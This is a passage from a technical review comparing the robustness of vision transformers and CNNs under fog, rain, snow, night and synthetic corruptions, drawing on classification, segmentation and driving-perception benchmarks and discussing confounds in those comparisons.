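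Engineers describe this in terms of spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across the image. Fine texture and pixel noise have high frequencies, and broad gradients have low ones. Park and Kim found that attention layers mostly weaken high frequencies, while convolutions amplify them. When they added random noise in one frequency band at a time, ResNet was vulnerable to high-frequency noise and ViT to low-frequency noise. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) also reports that CNNs depend more than ViTs on high-frequency texture.

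If this carries over to driving, attention should help at night, when photon noise varies from pixel to pixel. It should help less with fog or lens flare, whose effects vary more smoothly across the image. This is only an extrapolation, because the experiments used artificial noise and filters, and fog also reduces contrast.

Smoothing can also remove useful detail. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) argues mathematically that attention layers can act only as low-pass filters, which weaken high frequencies relative to low ones, and that fine detail therefore fades as a ViT gets deeper. A pedestrian 100 m away, about 9 pixels high in the earlier example, is smaller than one 16-pixel patch. Jeeveswaran, Kathiresan and colleagues compared transformer and CNN backbones in object detection and segmentation. Transformer features were more robust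 to distribution shifts and corruptions in both tasks, but CNNs were better at detection in higher-resolution images.

### Texture and shape

Snow changes the surface of a parked car more than its outline, so a network that recognises objects by shape should cope better with snow than one that relies on texture. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks rely on shape or texture, using images that combined, for example, the shape of an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. CNNs trained on ImageNet tended to name the texture, while people tended to name the shape. Later studies found less texture bias in ViTs, and the survey *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) still attributes their robustness largely to "the shape bias of self-attention".

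In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original finding. They point out that the texture filled the background as well as the object, which gave it more weight in the image, and that it also contained some colour and local shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

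Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They blurred texture with a filter that preserves edges, and disrupted local shape by cutting the image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffling the pieces. The table gives the percentage of normal accuracy that models and people kept.

| | Texture suppressed | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% |
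| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 62% |
| ViT | 92% | 64% |
| People | 98% | 76% |

The older ResNet-50 depended much more on local shape than on texture. Modern training brought the same architecture close to the ViT, so most of the difference in their reliance on local shape came from training. Part of the improvement may be specific to this test, because some modern training methods alter images in ways that resemble its shuffling.

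The older type of test does not separate the architectures neatly either. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) ran it on 13 models in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*. A large ViT got 47% of the images right, and a smaller ViT got 31%. ConvNeXt-B, a CNN that borrows design choices from transformers and is about the same size as the smaller ViT, also got 31%. Swin-B, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, got 27%. A preference for shape may not be a good guide to robustness anyway. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work in which neither bias reliably predicted how well a model generalised.

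### Shortcuts and missing information

A network learns whatever distinguishes the classes in its training data, and the easiest distinction may fail elsewhere. To test for such shortcuts, Pinto and colleagues joined a handwritten digit and a photograph into one image. In training, for example, a 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to give the answer. They then replaced one half at random. Every model still scored at least 95% when the photographs were random, but only 48% to 53%, about the level of guessing, when the digits were. Both the CNNs and the transformers had learned the digits and largely ignored the photographs. A driving model might similarly learn to find lanes only by their white paint and fail in snow, even with the kerb and wheel tracks in view.

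Pinto and colleagues also replaced the backgrounds of photographs, and attention did not prevent models from relying on the background. Accuracy was lower with a background from a different class than with one from the same class, by 2.9 to 3.6 percentage points for the ConvNeXt models, 4.0 to 4.5 for the transformers and 4.5 to 7.0 for BiT, an older family of CNNs based on ResNet.

No architecture can recover information that is missing from the image. If fog hides every trace of a cyclist and 2% of such scenes contain one, a model is most accurate when it always answers "no cyclist", but it then misses every cyclist. Attention could help if something elsewhere in the frame revealed the cyclist, such as the glow of a lamp, but then the image would still contain the information.

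### A bound on the error under shift

A result in learning theory, which Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010, helps to show where an architecture could make a difference. It concerns models that choose between two answers, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and relates their error in the conditions they were trained on (the source, S) to their error in new conditions (the target, T). For every model h in a set H of possible models,

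ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of model h in the source and target conditions. Two models in H may disagree more often on images from one condition than on images from the other. The divergence term, ½ d(S, T), is the largest such difference in disagreement rate for any pair of models in H. The joint error λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that a single model in H can achieve.

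Suppose a model has an error of 5% by day, the divergence term between day and night is 0.20, and the best single model has errors of 2% by day and 4% at night. The first model's error at night is then at most 0.05 + 0.20 + (0.02 + 0.04) = 0.31, or 31%. The actual error could be far lower, so a backbone with a smaller bound does not necessarily make fewer errors.

We can apply the bound to a backbone by treating its features as the input and the possible heads as H. Of the bound's terms, an architecture could most plausibly change the divergence, by giving a pedestrian similar features by day and at night. The arguments about shape and smoothing are claims that attention does this. But a small divergence is not enough. A backbone that produced identical features for every image would have zero divergence but a large λ, because no head could distinguish images with pedestrians from those without.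 Information loss also sets a minimum for λ that no architecture can lower.

More varied training images or better pretraining could also reduce the divergence, so the bound gives no particular reason to expect an advantage from attention. Only experiments can show whether there is one.

### The first comparisons

Most of these experiments use image classifiers trained on ImageNet and test them on five variants of it:

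- ImageNet-C applies artificial corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and snow. Its score is the error relative to that of AlexNet, a CNN from 2012, so lower is better and 100 means as many errors as AlexNet.
- ImageNet-A contains real photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.
- Stylized-ImageNet replaces textures but keeps shapes.
- ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons and other renditions of the classes.
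- ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.

Early results strongly favoured transformers. *In Transformer We Trust?* cites one in which a ViT classified 28.1% of ImageNet-A correctly and a comparable BiT model only 6.5%. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that such studies often compared models that differed in size, training data and training method. A typical pairing was ResNet-50, with about 25 million weights, and ViT-B, with about 86 million.

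Bai and colleagues instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a ViT with about 22 million weights. They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs (passes through the data), and both reached about 77% accuracy on its ordinary photographs. DeiT-S was still more robust, scoring 48.0 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, compared with 57.9 for ResNet-50.

They then varied the training of ResNet-50, and the best version scored 52.3 on ImageNet-C. Bai and colleagues conclude that training differences are not the key to the gap, but by their figures, better training closed 5.6 of the 9.9 points on ImageNet-C and 2.5 of the 4.7 on Stylized-ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, it raised ResNet-50 only from 3.2% to 6.3%, compared with 12.2% for DeiT-S. However, ImageNet-A is unfair to ResNet-50 because its makers removed the photographs that a ResNet-50 classified correctly.

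Two further experiments suggested that transformers' robustness came from their architecture. When Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to imitate the outputs of DeiT-S, it scored 54.2 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, while DeiT-S trained to imitate ResNet-50 scored 49.3. They also built a hybrid with convolutional layers followed by transformer layers, and it beat ResNet-50 by 2.5 percentage points on Stylized-ImageNet. But a transformer layer contains more than attention, so these results did not show which part was responsible.

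### CNNs redesigned on the model of transformers

Two members of the same team, Bai and Xie, took part in a follow-up that reached the opposite conclusion about attention. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, trained CNNs and DeiT-S with one 300-epoch method and gave the CNNs three features of transformers, but no attention:

- They cut the image into separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels at the start, as a ViT does. In one CNN, this alone improved the ImageNet-C score from 50.1 to 44.3, although accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 79.7% to 78.5%.
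- They enlarged the filters from 3 by 3 to as much as 11 by 11. Robustness generally improved with filter size and then levelled off.
- They removed two of the three activation layers and two of the three normalisation layers in each block. Activation layers apply a simple non-linear function to the features, and normalisation layers rescale them.

With all three changes, each of the four CNN designs tested beat DeiT-S on ImageNet-C, Stylized-ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The table shows results from Bai and colleagues after 100 epochs of training and from Wang and colleagues after 300.

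| Model | Epochs | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C (lower is better) | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual training | 100 | 76.9% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, best training found | 100 | 75.7% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 100 | 76.8% | 48.0 | 13.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 300 | 78.4% | 51.2 | 9.9% |
| DeiT-S | 300 | 79.8% | 42.8 | 16.2% |
| Redesigned CNN, most robust of four | 300 | 79.2% | 40.9 | 20.2% |

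This is strong evidence that a CNN without attention can be as robust as a transformer of similar size, but weaker evidence that CNNs are better. Wang and colleagues appear to have chosen the patch size, filter size and layers based on results from the same robustness tests, which would favour their designs over DeiT-S.

### Modern models at their best

Pinto and colleagues criticised matching the models' training, because cutting DeiT's training from 300 epochs to 100 and removing some of its usual training methods made it perform worse than it could. They instead used each model with its own standard training. All the models had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned on the smaller, more commonly used ImageNet.

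Among models with 87 or 88 million weights, the CNN ConvNeXt-B did better than the attention-based Swin-B, scoring 52.6% against 49.7% on ImageNet-A and 62.5% against 59.6% on ImageNet-R. Of the larger versions, Swin-L scored higher on ImageNet-A, with 59.5% against 58.2%, while ConvNeXt-L scored very slightly higher on ImageNet-R. Pinto and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner.

They found none in calibration either. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the expected calibration error was 0.014 for the smaller ViT, 0.029 for ConvNeXt-B and 0.084 for Swin-B. On ImageNet-A, the ViT's error rose to 0.229, while the other two were at 0.083 and 0.088. A model that is well calibrated on familiar images can therefore be badly calibrated on unfamiliar ones.

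A low calibration error does not ensure that a model will tend to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. On ImageNet-R, 12 of the 13 models tended to be more confident when they were wrong, even though some had calibration errors of about 0.03. A car that slowed down only when its detector was unsure would get little protection from such a model.

### Real photographs sorted by type of shift

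Sketches and stylised images are very different from photographs taken in bad weather. For *OOD-CV-v2*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected real photographs of ten kinds of object, including cars, buses, bicycles and motorbikes, and sorted them by what was unusual: the weather, background, texture, shape or viewing angle. They also pasted people, animals and plants over objects to hide 40% to 60% of them. The weather set contained 1,282 objects.

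Every kind of shift lowered accuracy. A ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy fell from 83.9% on familiar images to 71.5% in unusual weather and 58.5% on partly hidden objects. The mAP of Faster R-CNN, the older object detector, fell from 40.6% to 28.3% in unusual weather.

Zhao and colleagues then replaced ResNet-50 with Swin-T, a small Swin transformer, and repeated each experiment five times. Swin-T was slightly more accurate on familiar images, but it lost about as much accuracy as ResNet-50 did under each shift, including weather. The architecture also made little difference for partly hidden objects, despite the early claims about occlusion. By contrast, PixMix, a method that mixes other pictures into the training images, raised the classifier's accuracy in unusual weather from 71.5% to 75.6% and the detector's mAP from 28.3% to 34.7%.

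This experiment is the closest of those described here to the driving question, because it used real weather and included object detection. However, it tested only one transformer and one CNN. Both classifiers also used the same training settings, which may have suited one better than the other.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add 14 kinds of change, each at five strengths, to pictures of 100 ImageNet classes. The changes were snow, rain, fog, smog, dust, sandstorms and eight artistic styles. Each model's score compares how much its error grew as the changes became stronger with how much AlexNet's did, so a score of 0.6 means the model's error grew 60% as much as AlexNet's.

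| Model | Type | Growth in error relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | Transformer | 0.926 |
| ResNet-152 | CNN | 0.790 |
| ConvNeXt | Modern CNN | 0.686 |
| DeiT3 | Transformer, modern training | 0.610 |
| VMamba | Neither | 0.574 |

ViT and DeiT3 have essentially the same architecture and the same training images, but different training methods. They differ by 0.316, about four times the difference between DeiT3 and ConvNeXt. VMamba, which processes image patches in sequence using an operation other than attention, did best.

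These scores do not show which model is best in fog, because they average results across weather and artistic styles, and the models' rankings varied with the type and strength of the change. The images are also artificial. Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP and DINOv2 to discard those that no longer showed the right object. Because DINOv2 is a vision transformer, this filtering may have favoured images that are easier for transformers to recognise.

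Researchers still disagree about whether attention improves robustness. *In Transformer We Trust?* acknowledges that many early comparisons were unfair but maintains that ViTs do better on natural shifts. The results above support only the narrower conclusion that well-trained transformers are more robust than older CNNs and about as robust as modern ones. Whether a transformer or a modern CNN does better depends on the models and the test. None of these experiments shows that attention itself gives an advantage that other design changes cannot match.

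### Other differences between the models

The training method is hard to equalise because the same settings do not suit both architectures. Bai and colleagues found that AdamW, the standard optimiser for transformers, worsened ResNet-50's ImageNet-C score from 56.9 to 59.3, whereas transformers train poorly with the older optimiser that suits ResNet. Training length also matters. Ponnock found that robustness kept developing after accuracy on familiar images had nearly levelled off, so stopping early can make one model look less robust than another. The preparation of the test images can also have a large effect. When Pinto and colleagues changed this preparation, the smallest BiT model's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 11.0% to 26.9%.

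Augmentation, the random alteration of training images, can change which model does better. Bai and colleagues tested the models on images partly covered by patches designed to mislead them. DeiT-S, trained with augmentation, scored 47.7%, while ResNet-50, trained without it, scored 19.7%. Adding CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised ResNet-50's score to 49.1%. But CutMix combined with a second method that applies random distortions barely changed ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-C and lowered its accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet. An augmentation that helps with mud on a lens may therefore do little against fog.

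Larger models are usually more robust, though partly because they are more accurate to begin with. In the tests by Dünkel and colleagues, the small version of DeiT3 scored 0.747 and the large version 0.574 (lower is better). Matching models by their number of weights is an imperfect way to compare them at equal size. Pinto and colleagues note that two versions of the large ViT have about 305 million weights each, but the one with smaller patches needs four times as much computation.

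Pretraining can have a larger effect than the choice between modern architectures. Dünkel and colleagues tested one ViT architecture with several kinds of pretraining. It scored 0.926 after ordinary training on ImageNet and 0.722 after pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k. With DINO, which learns from images without labels, it scored 0.636 using only the original ImageNet images. The pretraining method matters as well as the amount of data, and this complicates comparisons that use frozen foundation models.

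The age of the models matters too. In the tests by Pinto and colleagues, the best of the older BiT models scored 30.8% on ImageNet-A and ConvNeXt-B scored 52.6%, although both are CNNs pretrained on ImageNet-21k and the BiT model has about ten times as many weights. Among transformers, the smaller ViT scored 24.2% and Swin-B 49.7%. Both differences are much larger than the 3 points between ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B. The CNN in driving studies is often a ResNet, so when a newer transformer beats it in the rain, the cause may be several years of general progress in network design and training.

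## Driving models tested on artificially degraded images

In the tests on ordinary photographs, transformers and modern CNNs were about equally robust. Street scenes are different because a model has to pick out many objects at once, some of them small and far away. Labelled driving images in fog or snow are scarce, so researchers often create test sets, called corruption benchmarks, by degrading clear images with software.

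### How a corruption benchmark is made

For segmentation, the usual starting point is Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries, with a class label for every pixel. *SegFormer* (2021), which introduced a transformer of the same name, describes how to turn the 500 validation images in Cityscapes into a benchmark called Cityscapes-C. Software applies 16 corruptions, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression, each at several severity levels. A model trained only on clear images labels every degraded version, and its score is the average mIoU.

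The scene and its labels stay the same, so any drop in the score comes from the corruption rather than a different street. But the average can conceal large differences between corruptions. SegFormer-B5, the largest version of the model, scored 82.4 on the clear images and averaged 65.8 across the 16 corruptions, with scores ranging from 40.7 to 81.0. Weather is only one of the four categories, so a model can do well overall by coping with noise and compression. The average also depends on which severity levels count. *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2022) included only three severity levels for the noise corruptions in Cityscapes-C.

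### Results on Cityscapes-C

Most of the scores below come from *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (Guo, Stutz and Schiele, 2023). The ConvNeXt-T scores come from Zhou and colleagues.

| Model | Type | Clear images | Cityscapes-C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | Older CNN | 65.9 | 28.0 | 42% |
| DeepLabv3+ (ResNet-101) | Older CNN | 77.1 | 39.4 | 51% |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 78.1 | 47.3 | 61% |
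| ConvNeXt-T | Modern CNN | 79.0 | 54.4 | 69% |
| SETR | Transformer | 79.5 | 63.1 | 79% |
| SegFormer-B5 | Transformer | 82.4 | 65.8 | 80% |
| FAN-B-Hybrid | Convolution and attention | 82.2 | 67.3 | 82% |

The comparison between DeepLabv3+ and SegFormer-B5 made attention look very effective, but it is mainly of historical interest because the two models differed in training and age as well as architecture. *SegFormer* took the DeepLabv3+ scores from *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Kamann and Rother, 2019), which tested that model with six convolutional backbones.

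Swin-T is also a transformer, yet its retention was only 10 percentage points above that of DeepLabv3+ and 19 below that of SegFormer-B5. Attention alone therefore does not make a model robust. Size may explain part of the spread, since Swin-T is the smallest Swin model and SegFormer-B5 is the largest SegFormer. ConvNeXt-T, which has no attention, did better than Swin-T at about the same size, roughly 28 million weights. Zhou and colleagues found the same order on ImageNet-C. The table has no large ConvNeXt to compare with SegFormer-B5.

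Guo, Stutz and Schiele found a weakness in how attention works in several transformers. Nearly all patches gave most of their attention to the same few patches, and adding noise to the image could completely change which ones. They modified FAN-B-Hybrid to average each patch with its neighbours before the attention step, and added a training penalty for different patches attending to the same places. Together, these changes raised its Cityscapes-C score from 67.3 to 69.7. The penalty alone raised it to 69.4, whereas Ponnock found no benefit from a similar penalty in small ViTs.

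A different training method can also make a model more robust without changing its architecture. *Global Average Feature Augmentation for Robust Semantic Segmentation with Transformers* (2024) describes one that alters the model's features during training. It improved SegFormer-B5's retention on Cityscapes-C by 6.5%, and that of smaller versions by about 8%.

Larger surveys do not settle whether attention-based models are more robust, partly because of how they classify models. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) covers 76 segmentation models, judged by their worst score on any of 15 corruptions, and reports that transformer backbones were significantly more robust. But it counts the most robust model, InternImage, as a transformer. InternImage uses deformable convolution, in which the image determines where each filter takes its samples, so it is a CNN by the definitions used here. *Benchmarking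 the Robustness of Instance Segmentation Models* (2021) found high robustness in two transformer backbones, Swin and MViTv2-T, and in the convolutional backbone SpineNet.

### Nineteen degradations of a driving camera

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Panoptic Segmentation for Automated Driving*, chose degradations that a car's camera might meet, including darkness, mud and water on the lens. Panoptic segmentation labels every pixel and also separates individual objects, such as two adjacent cars. Its score, panoptic quality (PQ), is the average overlap of the correctly found segments multiplied by

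TP / (TP + ½ FP + ½ FN),

where TP is the number of segments found, FP the number of false ones and FN the number missed. If a model finds 8 segments with an average overlap of 0.8, adds 2 false ones and misses 4, its PQ is 0.8 × 8 / (8 + 1 + 2) = 0.58, or 58 out of 100.

The study reports that "ViT-based" backbones were more robust. That group was one model, OneFormer, tested with Swin-L, ConvNeXt-L and ConvNeXt-XL backbones. Both ConvNeXt backbones are convolutional and did slightly better overall than Swin-L. The table gives PQ at the strongest of three severity levels.

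| Degradation | OneFormer with Swin-L | OneFormer with ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 68.5 |
| Mud on the lens | 60.0 | 64.7 |
| Fog | 56.9 | 59.3 |
| Darkness | 52.5 | 53.5 |
| Droplets on the lens | 36.6 | 31.6 |
| Rain | 36.1 | 36.6 |
| Motion blur | 27.8 | 28.6 |
| Snow | 21.5 | 20.5 |
| Gaussian (random) noise | 7.4 | 11.5 |

The large difference was between OneFormer and the older models. OneFormer with the ConvNeXt backbones had an average PQ of 55.9, compared with 33.0 for Panoptic-DeepLab with a ResNet backbone. Size may be one cause, since OneFormer has 220 to 372 million weights and the two older models have 41 to 47 million. Another possible cause is OneFormer's head, which uses attention with every backbone. Attention in the backbone cannot be the cause, because ConvNeXt has none.

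Wang, Zhao and colleagues name droplets on the lens and Gaussian noise as the most harmful factors, though they say it is hard to relate Gaussian noise to real driving. The ranking also depends on how strong they made each effect. Their rain levels were 50, 100 and 200 mm an hour, so even the lightest was at the threshold of what Yang and colleagues call violent rain, while visibility was 150 m in their densest fog. The low scores in rain therefore don't show that ordinary rain is worse for a camera than dense fog. The severity scale for droplets was unreliable, because Swin-L scored 34.9 at the mildest level, 47.7 at the middle one and 36.6 at the strongest.

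The study also looked for a way to predict PQ from image quality. One measure of structural similarity between the degraded image and the clear original correlated at 0.975 with the PQ of OneFormer with ConvNeXt-L. Measures that need no original correlated much more weakly, at about 0.6 in magnitude. A car in fog has no clear copy of the same frame, so it could not use the better measure.

### Models that build a view from above

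Many driving systems, such as BEVFormer, merge images from several cameras into an overhead map of the surroundings. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested 33 such models, 30 of which use only cameras, for the RoboBEV benchmark in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*. They degraded the nuScenes validation images at three severity levels with eight corruptions: brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur, reduced colour depth, failed cameras and lost frames.

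The main score, the nuScenes detection score (NDS), combines mAP with how accurately the model estimates the position, size, direction and speed of the objects it finds. Models therefore keep a larger share of their NDS on degraded images than they would of a score for detection alone. In the failed-camera test, the models lost two, four or five of their six cameras, which left 39% of the views on average. DETR3D, one of the detectors, kept 68% of its NDS.

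Two versions of BEVDet have the same image size and later stages, so their backbones can be compared fairly directly. The figures are percentages of each version's clear-weather NDS, which was 0.377 with ResNet-50 and 0.404 with a small Swin transformer.

| Corruption | BEVDet with ResNet-50 | BEVDet with Swin |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 68% | 54% |
| Darkness | 29% | 12% |
| Fog | 65% | 61% |
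| Snow | 17% | 17% |
| Motion blur | 55% | 53% |
| All eight | 52% | 46% |

In darkness, the Swin version did worse even in absolute terms, with an NDS of about 0.05 compared with 0.11 for the CNN version. The smoothing argument would suggest the opposite for night driving. This is only one pair of models, but the attention-based backbone had no general advantage over even an old CNN.

Attention in the later stages looked more useful. A model that builds its map by forward projection estimates each pixel's distance and places the pixel's features at that point on the map. A model that uses backward projection starts from places on the map, or from candidate objects, and looks up the matching features in the images. If snow corrupts a distance estimate, forward projection puts the features in the wrong place. Xie and colleagues found that the depth estimates of BEVDepth, a forward-projection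 model, were least accurate in snow and darkness, which also lowered its detection score most. DETR3D, which uses attention to look up features and estimates no depth map, kept 45% of its score in snow, compared with 21% for BEVDepth.

However, DETR3D received images with eight times as many pixels as BEVDepth. It also started from the weights of FCOS3D, a detector already trained to locate objects in driving images, while BEVDepth did not. When Xie and colleagues tested such pretraining on BEVDet with a ResNet-101 backbone, average retention rose from 53% to 56%. Retention improved in darkness (29% to 37%) and snow (21% to 25%) but fell in fog (64% to 55%). The average was still well below DETR3D's 71%, so the earlier training explains only part of the difference.

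Xie and colleagues also gave BEVDet a backbone from CLIP, the vision foundation model. With the backbone frozen, clear-weather NDS fell from 0.350 to 0.222 and retention fell from 59% to 53%. Training the head first and then fine-tuning the whole model worked best, giving an NDS of 0.371 and a retention of 61%. Adding the benchmark's own corruptions to the training images raised retention far more, from 59% to 82% for the ordinary BEVDet. Xie and colleagues advise against this when comparing models, because the score then no longer measures how a model copes with unfamiliar conditions.

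A high score in clear conditions did not guarantee robustness either. Sparse4D scored 0.544 on clear images and DETR3D 0.422, but Sparse4D kept only 55% of its score under corruption while DETR3D kept 71%, so both scored about 0.30. Using more past frames often helped. In darkness, a version of the detector SOLOFusion that used a long history kept 58% of its score, compared with 52% for a version that used a short one.

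In *Exploring Sensor Impact and Architectural Robustness in Adverse Weather on BEV Perception*, Kumar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared transformer-based and geometry-based ways of combining sensor data into a view from above. They simulated obstructed cameras, radar and lidar and found the transformer-based designs consistently more robust. With the cameras obstructed, the best model, BEVCar, reached an overlap of 45.6% for vehicles, against 37.9% for MMTraP and 36.0% for CVT. Backward projection also seemed to withstand obstruction better than forward projection, which agrees with RoboBEV's results.

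The differences between the three models were statistically significant, but they don't isolate the effect of attention. BEVCar combines its cameras with radar and has a frozen DINOv2 backbone, according to its developers' page at the University of Freiburg. The radar still works when only the cameras are obstructed, and DINOv2 is extensively pretrained. CVT, the weakest of the three, is itself a transformer.

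### Whether synthetic weather predicts results in real weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, took segmentation models trained on Cityscapes and scored them on 15 synthetic corruptions and on ACDC, the Swiss images of real fog, night, rain and snow. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the real scores rose with the synthetic ones in a perfect straight line, and 0 would mean that there was no linear relationship.

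| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are reliable for comparing models, though not for every kind of weather. The overall figure probably overstates this reliability, because they compared raw scores, and a model that is better at segmentation in general will tend to score higher on both synthetic and real tests. Even with that inflation, scores on synthetic fog accounted for only 12% of the variation in scores on real fog (0.349 squared). Scores on images overlaid with a picture of frost were a better predictor. None of the 15 corruptions simulated rain. The brightness result is little guide to performance at night, because this corruption makes images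 brighter, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues use it to represent strong light.

Synthetic images can also exaggerate or understate the differences between models. Guo, Stutz and Schiele give ACDC scores for most of the models in their Cityscapes-C comparison. SegFormer-B5 led Swin-T, another transformer, by 18.5 points on the synthetic Cityscapes-C images but by only 5.7 in ACDC's real weather (62.0 to 56.3). Swin-T's lead over DeepLabv3+, an older CNN, grew from 7.9 points to 14.7.

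Such mismatches arise partly because many synthetic effects change how an image looks without removing the information that real weather would remove. The standard fog corruption, for example, ignores distance. If it halves the contrast everywhere, the coat and the wall from the earlier fog example stay 40 brightness steps apart at any distance, whereas in real fog the difference shrinks as they get farther away, until it disappears. Wang, Zhao and colleagues used a fog model that includes distance and criticise earlier driving benchmarks for leaving it out.

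Darkening a daytime photograph in software without adding noise reduces the signal and the noise by the same factor, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays as high as by day. In a real night image it is much lower. Drawing snowflakes over a clear photograph leaves the road bare and its markings visible. Synthetic snow still had the highest correlation with its real counterpart, so a corruption can be useful for ranking models without looking realistic. Other corruptions, such as heavy noise, opaque patches on the lens and failed cameras, do remove information.

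Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) provide some further support for synthetic tests. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, they report that their detectors' results in synthetic weather were consistent with those on real data. They acknowledge that a gap remains, partly because real conditions often combine several problems.

Xie and colleagues compared histograms of pixel brightness in synthetic and real images and found similar trends. This is weak evidence that the synthetic images are realistic, because they also found that such histograms do not predict how much a model's score falls. Motion blur, for example, barely changed the histogram but lowered scores considerably. In a more informative test, they trained FCOS3D on daytime images, with and without synthetic corruptions, and tested it on real night images. Adding the corruptions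 raised its NDS at night from 0.085 to 0.125, compared with about 0.39 by day. When they trained it on dry-weather images and tested it on rainy ones, the corruptions raised its NDS from 0.320 to 0.330, compared with 0.385 in dry weather. The synthetic corruptions were therefore similar enough to real darkness and rain to help, but they closed only about 13% of the gap at night and 15% in rain.

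## Driving models trained in clear weather and tested on real fog, rain, snow and night

Synthetic weather leaves out some of what real weather does to an image, so a more realistic test is to train a model on clear images and run it on photographs taken in bad weather. But nobody can film the same traffic both with and without fog, so the clear and foggy test images always differ in other ways. Some of the results below depend on those differences as much as on the weather.

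### The datasets and their labels

Most of these tests use ACDC, the Swiss images introduced earlier. Sakaridis and colleagues filmed for several days, mainly in towns, and kept only the footage where the fog, darkness, rain or snow was intense. Each recording contains only one of the four conditions, so ACDC has no rainy nights. The team chose about 1,000 images per condition, with at least 20 seconds or 50 metres between any two from the same recording. For each condition, they share the labels of 400 images for training and about 100 for checking models, and keep the labels of the other 500 private for testing.

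Labelling one ACDC image took 3.3 hours on average. The matching clear photographs helped the annotators label roads and buildings, but not cars and people, because the traffic was different when those photographs were taken. For cars and people, the annotators had only the surrounding video. If fog hid a pedestrian throughout the video, the pedestrian would have no label, and a model would lose no points for missing them. ACDC scores therefore probably understate the harm when bad conditions hide something completely.

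BDD100K is a much larger collection of driving videos, mostly from American roads. About 40% of the images in its object-detection set show night scenes, but bad weather is rare in its segmentation set. Sakaridis and colleagues looked through all 10,000 segmentation images and found 1,346 with fog, night, rain or snow, only 23 of them with fog. They consider these labels unreliable because the BDD100K annotators had no special procedure for areas that were hard to see. BDD100K is therefore more useful as a source of clear training images than as a test of segmentation in bad weather.

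### Five detectors trained on clear days

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors to find cars, buses, trucks and people, using 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. They then tested the detectors on 3,563 other clear BDD100K images and on ACDC. Three of the detectors, the small YOLOv8n and the medium-sized YOLOv8m and YOLO11m, belong to the YOLO family, which predicts all boxes in a single pass. The other two were Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR, which is a transformer.

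The table gives each detector's mAP50 and its average retention over the four ACDC conditions.

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
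| DETR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

Night was the worst condition for every detector and lowered mAP50 by 50% to 63%. Rain lowered it by 19% to 35% and snow by 16% to 24%. Fog lowered it by at most 3%, and three of the detectors did slightly better in fog than in clear weather.

Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its score and DETR the smallest. Mahin and colleagues conclude that DETR, the transformer-based detector, was the most sensitive to changes in weather and light.

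### Whether the result counts against transformers

DETR's main problem was its low score in clear weather. It scored 0.28 on a clear day, lower than YOLO11m's 0.32 at night, so DETR had evidently not learned the task well.

The training settings are a likely cause. Mahin and colleagues trained all five detectors with a learning rate of 0.001, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. In *FR-DETR*, Nguyen and Le (2026) used a rate ten times lower for a detector from the same family. Using identical settings can put one architecture at a disadvantage, as Bai and colleagues found with ImageNet classifiers.

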